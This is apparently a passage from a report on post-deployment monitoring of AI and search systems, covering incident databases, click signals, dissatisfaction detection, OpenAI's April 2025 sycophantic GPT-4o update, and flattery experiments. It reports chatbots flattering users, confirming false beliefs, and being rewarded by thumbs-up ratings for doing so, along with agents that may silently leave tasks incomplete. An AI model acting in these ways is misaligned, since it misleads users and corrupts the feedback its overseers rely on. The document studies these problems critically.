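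OpenAI could have started looking earlier. In 2020, its staff saw people become dependent on Replika, a companion app that used one of its models. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Dai, Garcia and colleagues showed in tests that growth in r/ChatGPT posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support could have raised an alert in October 2024, about five months before the strange emails. They conclude that an analyst could have noticed the pattern in near real time.

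They also say that, without data on actual use, the posts don't show what caused the growth or how common such use was. People on the forum may have turned to ChatGPT for comfort more often, or they may only have become more willing to say so. The posts also don't show how many people came to harm, because the growth includes posts from people who say ChatGPT helped them, for example through a divorce. The trend was a reason to start checking conversations for distress, which OpenAI could have done much sooner.

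### Incident databases

A developer can learn from other companies' failures as well as its own, and several organisations collect reports of such failures. These collections depend heavily on the press because of the lack of information sharing about incidents, which Rao and colleagues list among the main obstacles to monitoring.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The page for *Incident 16*, which involves Google Photos, links to 23 press reports, 17 of them from 2015. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,618. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July by theme. The largest groups are scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25), while 11 incidents concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or relationships.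 Many of these entries are about people misusing AI, so a developer who wants to know how models fail has to filter the entries.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI worldwide. It covers both incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. One version of the list, whose newest item was from 14 September 2026, had about 17,629 entries, and another, whose newest item was from 16 September, had about 17,048. The total can evidently fall as well as rise, perhaps because the software merges or reclassifies stories. The newest item on the first list was a warning by China's spy chief about AI and national security, not a report of a system failing.

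The third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to sort them by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under EU law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final, joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is a low standard for severity, so small changes in the number of "severe" incidents are weak evidence of a real change.

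| Collection | Source of cases | Who classifies them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly from the press | Editors, with some automatic labels | Numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News stories worldwide | Software | About 17,000 to 17,600 in September 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Language models | The same cases |

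The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, but the two collections count different things, so the gap doesn't mean that the database misses nine incidents in ten.

### Why the counts are not rates

Booth (2026) reports in TIME that, according to the AI Incident Database, reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. A large increase in the use of AI could explain this, even if AI has become safer. As with complaints, the count rises with use and with the likelihood that a harm is reported. If use doubles and a harm becomes 50% more likely to reach the database, the count triples even if the risk per use stays the same.

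None of the three collections records how often people used the systems, so they cannot show whether a chatbot with 20 incidents is more dangerous than one with five. The first may have ten times as many users. The OECD compares incidents with all news about AI, and notes that incidents' share has fallen even though they seem to receive more attention. But that share depends on what journalists write about, so it would fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' profits.

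The editors' own work also affects the count. When Atherton saw reports of AI-generated videos in Kosovo's election, he looked for earlier cases in the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. His search preserved cases that the international press had ignored, but he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Many entries also describe old events, such as one added in the summer of 2026 about Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023. A graph of incidents by entry date would therefore put some in the wrong year.

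Duplicates are another problem. The AI Incident Database includes the Times' 2023 test of photo apps among the reports for Incident 16, but it also has a separate entry, *Incident 587*, for the apps' failure to label primates. The separate entry is defensible, since failing to find a gorilla is a different fault from insulting a person. The OECD's software, however, logged an article on the same subject as an incident of May 2023, *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023). The stated reason was the harm done in 2015.

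Trends in the share of each type of incident can also mislead. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while video, voice and image generators now account for around half of all reported incidents. As with the ratios used in drug safety, the share of one type can fall just because reports of another type have grown. Journalists may also tire of a familiar fault and stop reporting it.

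Dai and colleagues argue that social media favours problems that make good posts. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was easy to demonstrate, often funny, and seemed to affect everyone. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical answers in one language would be harder to show in a popular screenshot, however many people it harmed. These collections are most useful as lists of things to test for. A company about to release a photo classifier can learn from Incident 16 what to check, regardless of how common such errors are.

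### Investigating a single press report

Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot told a reader it was safe to combine two medicines that are dangerous together. The company first has to verify the story. A screenshot can be fake or leave out earlier messages, so engineers should ask the reader for the full conversation and permission to look it up in the logs. They also need the date, the model version and any settings the reader had changed. Some users provoke bad answers on purpose, as many did when ChatGPT became sycophantic. A provoked answer can still reveal a fault, but it is weaker evidence of what ordinary users see.

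Next, engineers try to reproduce the answer on the same version, which can take hundreds of attempts. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer once in 100 tries on average, there is an 82% chance that 20 attempts will produce only safe answers, and about a 5% chance that 300 will. Once the fault appears, engineers can change one detail at a time, as Twitter's users did with the ties. They might find that the chatbot gives the wrong answer only when the user writes a brand name.

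The company should then search its complaints, social media and the incident databases for similar cases. Other people may have described the same fault in different words, so searching only for the newspaper's phrasing would miss some cases. Similar cases can show which other medicines or languages are affected, but the number found doesn't show how common the fault is.

To estimate how many conversations contain the dangerous answer, the company needs a random sample of relevant conversations, within the limits of its privacy rules. If users have 40,000 conversations a week about these medicines, and pharmacists find the dangerous answer in 4 of 500 chosen at random, the best estimate is 0.8%, or 320 conversations a week. Because the sample contains so few bad answers, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 810. Some of these users will have ignored the advice or checked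 it with a doctor, so the company would have to ask users whether they took the medicines.

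## Reading clicks, retries and other behaviour

A search company hears from few of its users, but it can record every click they make. These implicit signals take no extra effort from users and cover people who would never complain or talk to a journalist. However, people don't click on search results to give feedback, so analysts have to infer what the behaviour means, and the obvious interpretation is often wrong.

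### What a click shows

A click shows that an item looked worth opening at its place in the list, but the page behind it may still be useless. A user who doesn't click may have rejected the item or never looked that far down.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students at Cornell University who were using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but were much more likely to click the top one first.

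Google usually puts the better result first, so the students may have chosen well. To check, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results for some students in a second, smaller group. Some saw the top two results swapped, some saw the whole page in reverse, and the rest saw Google's normal order. Other people judged how relevant each result looked.

When the judges preferred the top result in a normal list, students who clicked only one of the first two chose the top one 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred the second result, students still chose the top one 5 times out of 7 in normal lists and 10 times out of 17 in swapped lists. The samples are small, but people seem to partly trust the search engine's order over their own judgement.

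Students who saw the results in reverse order also clicked on less relevant ones, presumably because they had seen nothing better. A click may therefore show only that the other results looked worse.

### Correcting for position

The usual correction splits the click rate into two parts:

chance of a click = chance of being seen × chance of a click if seen

Suppose 10% of users click item A, in a place everyone sees, and 4% click item B, in a place only a quarter of users see. A's corrected rate is 10% / 1 = 10%, and B's is 4% / 0.25 = 16%. B appeals to a larger share of the people who see it, so the company should probably move it up, even though A gets more clicks overall.

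Weighting each click by one divided by the item's chance of being seen gives the same result. If each item appears 1,000 times, A's 100 clicks count once each, and B's 40 clicks count four times each, giving B 160. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) use these weights to train a ranking system on clicks.

The company can estimate how likely users are to see a result in each position without tracking their eyes. In a random share of searches, it swaps the top result with, say, the sixth. If the original top result gets clicks in 20% of searches when it is first and in 5% when it is sixth, the estimate is that users are a quarter as likely to see a result in sixth place as in first. The method needs only these ratios, because multiplying every weight by the same number would not change which ranking comes out best.

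The researchers tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the top 21. Results in the lowest places had about 12% of the top result's chance of being seen, so a click there counts about eight times as much as a click on the top result. They then trained a ranking on three weeks of ordinary clicks. In a live test, it did significantly better than the search engine's hand-tuned ranking.

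In simulations, a system that ignored position hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, because the extra clicks had the same bias, while a system that corrected for it kept improving. With few clicks, the uncorrected system did better, because a handful of clicks with large weights can distort the corrected one.

The result also depends on a roughly correct estimate of the chance that users see each item. If half of users see item B instead of a quarter, its corrected rate is 8% and A is the better item. In the simulations, overestimating small chances did little damage, but underestimating them could do more.

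The formula assumes that a user who sees an item is equally likely to click it in any position, but the Cornell students' trust in the top result contradicts this. Swapping results captures some of this effect, because a result that moves down loses trust as well as attention. But trust may help poor results more than good ones, and a single weight for each position cannot account for that difference. The researchers say their model can be extended to include trust.

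Weighting cannot correct for items that the system never shows. If a job site's model never shows engineering vacancies to women, the site will have no clicks to suggest that women wanted to see them. The site can discover the problem only by showing the vacancies to some women or by examining what its model shows to whom.

A simpler approach is to look at what people skip. If a user clicks the third result but not the second, the user probably saw both and preferred the third. In the 2005 study, such comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, compared with 90% agreement among the judges themselves. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that they are also accurate across a chain of reworded searches. However, they can only favour a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on them tends to reverse its ranking. This matters less for monitoring. If people suddenly begin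 to skip the top result more often, engineers have a good reason to investigate.

### Time spent after a click

A misleading title can attract clicks to a bad page. The Cornell researchers found that most of their click-based comparisons agreed slightly less well with the judges' assessments of the pages themselves than with their assessments of the short descriptions in the results. Many companies therefore also measure how long people stay on a page.

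Research is mixed on whether reading time indicates quality. Among the earlier studies that Joachims and colleagues review, one found that people spend longer on news stories that interest them, and another found that reading time and scrolling help to predict whether a web page is relevant. A third study, of people searching for information, found that reading time did not indicate relevance because it varied so much between people and tasks.

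A long visit to a page can reflect interest or difficulty. Someone who spends four minutes on a long article is probably interested in it, but someone who spends that long on a page about bus times may be unable to find the timetable. Time is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same page, shown at random to people with similar tasks. Even then, a shorter visit could mean that the new version is clearer or that people gave up sooner.

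### Good abandonment

A search without a click can be a success, though search engineers long treated it as a failure. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for cases like this, where the results page meets the user's need without a click or another search.

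They sampled abandoned searches from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, counting a search as abandoned if no click or further search followed within 24 hours. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. The table gives the share they judged "yes" or "maybe".

| Country | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
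| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits. When the researchers looked at Google's results pages, they judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in about 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on computers. In one case where it had not, someone searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport and the results did not give the fare. The logs did not record what each person wanted or whether they found it, so even the lower figures depend on the researchers' guesses.

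The percentages are also too old to apply to today's search engines, which answer many more questions directly. The problem has probably grown. Williams and colleagues (2016) point out in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* that most ways of measuring satisfaction with search rely on clicks and time spent, and that search companies try especially hard to satisfy phone users on the results page.

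Good abandonment also depends on what the user believes. If a search engine shows the wrong dose for a medicine at the top of the page, a user who trusts it will leave without clicking, just as they would if the dose were right. A user who doubts the answer will click on other results to check it. A company that counted every abandoned search as a success would therefore count wrong answers as successes when users believed them.

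### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

User behaviour can mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Two of the company's main long-term goals were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so by these measures the bug looked like a success.

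The users were searching more because they couldn't find what they wanted. They also clicked on more adverts, which had become more relevant compared with the ordinary results. Over time, some would presumably have moved to another search engine.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

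A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the company decides how many users see each version, so the number of users doesn't measure quality. Queries per session may fall because people find answers faster or because they give up, and may rise because people have to keep trying. The researchers therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure, since satisfied users come back more often.

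Suppose that people normally have five sessions a month with two queries in each, or ten queries. With the bug, they have 4.9 sessions with 2.25 queries in each, or about 11. Total queries rise by 10%, but sessions fall by 2%, which is the first sign that people are leaving. (These numbers are invented. Kohavi and colleagues do not say what happened to sessions during the real experiment, so it shows that queries and revenue can mislead, but not that sessions would have revealed the bug.)

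According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a book on online experiments, Bing still measures revenue but weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience. This seems sensible, but it has two weaknesses. First, people need time to change their habits, so a short test may miss the change. Kohavi and colleagues found that longer tests did not give more precise estimates for several of Bing's key measures. Second, people may return often to a service that harms them.

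Changes in how software records behaviour can also look like changes in behaviour. In another of Microsoft's experiments, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code made the page slightly slower, yet the number of recorded clicks went up. The likely reason is that browsers often move to the next page before they finish reporting a click, and the delay gave them more time.

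### Retries, edits and annoyance in chatbots

Chatbot users rarely click on links, and when they do, it is unclear what the click shows about the answer. Companies that make autocompletion tools for programmers can count how often people accept a suggestion, but in a conversation there may be nothing to accept. Chatbot developers have to look at other behaviour, nearly all of which can occur even when the answer was good.

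| Behaviour | Possible sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing a request | The chatbot misunderstood it | The user has thought of a better question |
| Asking for a new answer to the same request | The answer was bad | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Editing the output | It contained mistakes | The user is adapting a good draft |
| Copying the output | The user wants someone else to check it | It was useful |
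| Leaving | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |
| Expressing annoyance | The chatbot keeps failing | The user is annoyed about something else |

A user's next message often explains what was wrong with an answer. For example, a user might ask for a new answer and add "the last one ignored my budget". Nobody can read millions of conversations to find such remarks, so developers use language models to look for them.

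### How a model labels a user's reactions

The developer gives the language model a conversation, some definitions and usually a few examples. The model then labels each user message after the first, which has no earlier answer to react to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses six labels: praise, no feedback, and four kinds of negative feedback, in which the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for missing information.

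To check the model's labels, people label some of the same messages without seeing its answers. The developer then calculates the model's precision, which is the share of flagged messages that contain feedback, and its recall, which is the share of messages with feedback that it flags. If the human labellers often disagree with one another, neither number is very reliable.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for which of the six labels fitted.

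GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse, with a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%. If 100 messages contain feedback, a labeller with these scores finds 36 of them and wrongly flags 23 messages that contain none. Its recall was 69% when it was given only short extracts, so part of the difficulty is probably in following a long conversation. Newer models may do better, but a developer should measure their precision and recall on its own conversations before relying on the labels.

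The researchers found feedback in more than half of the user messages at later turns, but this doesn't show that most chatbot users give feedback most of the time. They took 75 of their 109 conversations from an earlier collection, whose compilers had labelled only messages that contained feedback. People who are happy with the first answer also tend to stop, so later turns come disproportionately from people who still want something.

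The figure is lower in a much larger dataset used in *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Of its 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction. GPT-4 labelled the conversations using patterns it had found in what users wrote when they gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The labels therefore cover users who never give ratings, but they may miss ways of showing dissatisfaction that are rare among users who do.

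### Annoyance in developers' prompts

Nam and colleagues found that Google's engineers used the thumbs buttons to rate only 0.6% of their coding assistant's replies. The researchers also tried to infer the engineers' mood from their next message, using a language model to score each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model classified about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons.

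At first, the model often classified messages containing pasted errors as negative, although an engineer who pastes "fatal error: build failed" may be calm. The researchers therefore had a model separate the engineer's own words from the error log and scored only those words.

Two researchers then labelled a sample of 50 messages per category. The model's labels matched theirs for 75% of messages overall, 85% of negative messages and 75% of neutral ones. The neutral figure matters most because these messages made up about nine in ten of those scored. If a quarter of them actually expressed satisfaction or annoyance, the model missed more feedback than it found. The model would still be useful for finding examples to investigate, which is the researchers' main purpose, but not for counting unhappy users.

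Engineers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so negativity accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who used it again. Many probably kept using a tool that annoyed them because it was still useful.

### Dissatisfaction that users don't express

Researchers who label other people's messages can find only the dissatisfaction that is visible in the text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The English data contained 107 conversations and 824 user messages, and 17.8% of the messages came straight after an answer the user had marked.

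The researchers tested whether software could detect these messages. Each detector's score is roughly the share of flagged messages that really followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over settings that range from flagging very few messages to flagging nearly all of them. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best detector that read only the user's message, a small model trained on part of the data, scored 33%. GPT-5.1, given at most two examples, scored about 26%.

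Even with the best detector, about two out of three flagged messages would be false alarms on average. The same small model scored 32% when given only ChatGPT's answer, without the user's reaction, so the reaction added little to what the model could infer from the answer. These scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers divided the data, and the dataset is too small to rank the detectors with confidence.

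Some detectors did better when they compared a message with the user's previous one, and one method improved from 20% to 33%. The previous message can supply context that a short reply lacks. For example, one user asked ChatGPT for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, then replied "SHORTER" to its attempt. A sudden change in how someone writes can also suggest dissatisfaction. But another dissatisfied user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", which sounds as if they liked the list.

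The same clues to dissatisfaction did not work in the other languages tested. For example, a Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but did not mark the answer as dissatisfying. The researchers had only 26 Japanese conversations, 20 Polish ones and six Spanish ones, so they cannot tell whether culture, language or the small samples explain this. A company that uses such clues to compare dissatisfaction across countries may only be measuring differences in how people write.

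An imperfect detector can still be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, because it makes similar mistakes with both. Suppose that 10% of messages express dissatisfaction with the old version and 13% with the new one. A detector that catches 36% of these messages and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would flag 6.3% of messages for the old version and 7.3% for the new one. The measured increase is about 16%, compared with a real increase of 30%, but the company would still notice it with enough conversations. The comparison fails if the new version changes how people write. For example, a friendlier chatbot may receive politer complaints, which the detector is more likely to miss.

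### Whether feedback helps to correct the model

Developers would like to use negative feedback to improve the model as well as to find faults. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions that had drawn negative feedback, then trained two smaller models on these answers. One of the trained models did better on a set of 80 short questions when GPT-4o-mini had seen the feedback before writing the answers. On longer, harder questions, both models did worse, with one model's score falling from 28.7 to 24.5.

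Praise was even less reliable. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Simply training a model to earn more praise might make it easier to misuse.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is more useful than this suggests and that the automatic judges are at fault. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve these 2,000 versions with or without simulated feedback. They also used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. The table shows the share of problems each model fixed.

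| Data | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test with inserted errors, even telling the larger model only that something was wrong raised its success rate from 86% to 90%.

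The researchers then had another model judge which answer was better in cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. For the larger model's answers to real conversations, the judge picked the corrected answer only 34% of the time. Style seems to affect the choices of model judges, which also tend to miss the same errors that the answering models cannot fix without feedback. Liu and colleagues also used models to score the answers, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback.

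The evidence from inserted errors is fairly strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. When people checked the verdicts on whether an answer had fixed the problem, agreement was 0.81. It was only 0.24 for real conversations, so the percentages for those are much less certain. The real cases are also somewhat circular, because "fixed" means that the new answer did what the feedback asked, which was easier for a model that had read the feedback. The title also overstates the result, since the larger model fixed 70% of the real problems without any feedback.

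A model that the researchers used to prepare their data classified only 48% of the negative feedback in real conversations as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The 48% figure may be the most useful one for monitoring, because a developer who counts personal wishes as failures will roughly double the apparent number of faults.

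Wang and colleagues had more success with training than Liu and colleagues. They used each answer that had dissatisfied a user as an example of what to avoid, and had the model being trained write a better one. This raised one model's score on the harder questions from 48.7 to 51.7. Users' annoyance may therefore be more useful for identifying bad answers than for showing what a good one would look like, although the two teams trained different models in different ways.

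### Mouse movements and gaze

A user who writes nothing may still move the mouse or scroll. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, paid online workers to question chatbots about topics of their choice. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In about half the tasks, the worker saw answers from two models side by side and chose the better one.

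Models given only the questions and answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, mainly because people have to scroll through long answers. Gaze data mattered more for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse.

That is a real improvement, but the prediction is still wrong more than a third of the time. Some workers read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer, so a developer who treated slow reading as a sign of interest would misjudge many of them. The task was also artificial, since workers had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on them.

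Mouse movements would be easy to collect from a real chatbot's website, but few users would let a chatbot company watch them through a webcam. Even perfect predictions would show only which answer people preferred. The researchers deliberately offered topics that workers had probably heard of but did not know well, so the workers may often have preferred a wrong answer.

### Silence, long sessions and unattended agents

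About a third of the conversations in Nam and colleagues' study consisted of a single request. Some of those engineers had what they needed, some gave up, and some may have used code with a mistake they hadn't noticed. None of them wrote a second message for a model to label, and the lack of one is least informative about the faults that users are least able to spot. Nam and colleagues also note that an engineer may be annoyed by a correct answer he doesn't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

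Long sessions are also hard to interpret. In the same study, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns on average, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Repeated failures probably explain some of this, because an engineer who gets a bad answer has to ask again. But a long conversation gives people more chances to express annoyance. If every message after the first had the same 8% chance of being negative, 22% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one negative message, compared with 53% of ten-turn conversations.

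Long sessions can be productive or enjoyable, and some are harmful. The people who wrote to OpenAI in March 2025 about ChatGPT's supposed insights into the universe had presumably had long conversations with it. A developer can learn more by comparing the length of a session with the difficulty of the task. Forty messages may be normal for a new piece of software, but they are a bad sign if the user only wants to change the colour of a button.

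When an AI agent works for hours while the user does something else, most of the signals in this section disappear, because the user isn't there to rephrase a request or get annoyed. If the agent tries a command six times, the log may look like a frustrated user's retries, even though no user was involved and the sixth attempt may have worked. If the agent finishes early, it may have worked efficiently or left out half the job. The user might discover a mistake two weeks later and correct it by hand without the agent's developer ever finding out.

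The developer of a coding agent can look at what happens to the code the agent writes. If programmers delete or rewrite most of it within a few days, something is probably wrong with it. If they keep the code, it may be good, or they may not have read it. The developer should therefore record whether anyone opened the files before accepting them, and leave unopened files out of the success rate.

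## When users approve of what harms them

Retries and deleted code are weak evidence of a fault, but they tend to become more common as a system gets worse. Ratings and return visits can also rise as a system gets worse, which makes it look better. If a chatbot tells a man that his ruinous business plan is brilliant, he may give the answer a thumbs-up and come back the next day. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days.

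### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One early warning was a series of admiring emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A count of complaints would have left out these emails because they were full of praise.

OpenAI was also preparing an update. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

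Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In both accounts, the company had a warning from its own experts but decided to launch because users liked the update.

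The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

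One possible reason the public objected to a version that had won its A/B test is that people in the test saw only their own conversations. People enjoy a compliment on their own plan and may think they deserve it, but a page of screenshots in which ChatGPT calls everyone a genius looks ridiculous. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

OpenAI changed its explanation slightly as it learned more. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have tipped the model into sycophancy. The changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.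 The thumbs data probably played a large part, but OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

The rollback solved only part of the problem. It restored a version from late March, called GG, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw HH, the version that annoyed people most, but the admiring emails had arrived before HH was released, so HH can't have caused the behaviour they described.

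OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to let some users opt in to early updates and to announce even small changes. Most importantly, it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company could have tested for sycophancy sooner, since its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

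### How users rate potentially harmful conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 paper on Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers instead measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects.

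They looked for three kinds of distortion potential. A conversation has reality distortion potential if, for example, Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives are spying on them. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person, and action distortion potential if the user has Claude write a break-up message and sends it unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

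The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential of each kind in fewer than one in 1,000. They then applied it to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

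Differences in subject matter do not seem to explain the higher ratings. People might rate conversations about relationships higher than failed attempts to fix code, but the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area. The ratings don't show that users liked the harmful part. A user might have given a thumbs-up because a message was well written, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. In its summary of the research, Anthropic adds that users usually sought such answers, with questions like "am I wrong?", so many got what they asked for.

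Users gave below-average ratings, however, when the conversation contained signs that they had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings.

Low ratings after a harmful action show only that people mark down harms they have noticed, not that ratings eventually reveal most harms. The researchers often identified a harmful action by the user's expression of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Someone who still believes that their relatives are spying on them has not noticed the harm, so they are unlikely to mark it down.

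### Experiments on flattering advice

Conversations from ordinary use can't show whether flattery causes high ratings, because people who seek flattery may differ from those who don't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by randomly assigning people to receive flattering or disapproving advice. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

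In the first two studies, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third study, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse or to disapprove of what the participant had done.

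The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
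| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery made people less willing to apologise and more likely to rate the advice highly. In the real conflicts, average willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower and intention to return for more advice was about 13% higher. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice.

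In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but its flattery affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. Labelling advice as coming from a chatbot is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

An important weakness of the experiments is that they compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism, including unfair criticism. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so the disapproving chatbot must have given bad advice to some participants who had behaved well. The results are good evidence that people like flattery and that it changes their judgement,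 but not that everyone in the flattered group was harmed. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they did in the following weeks.

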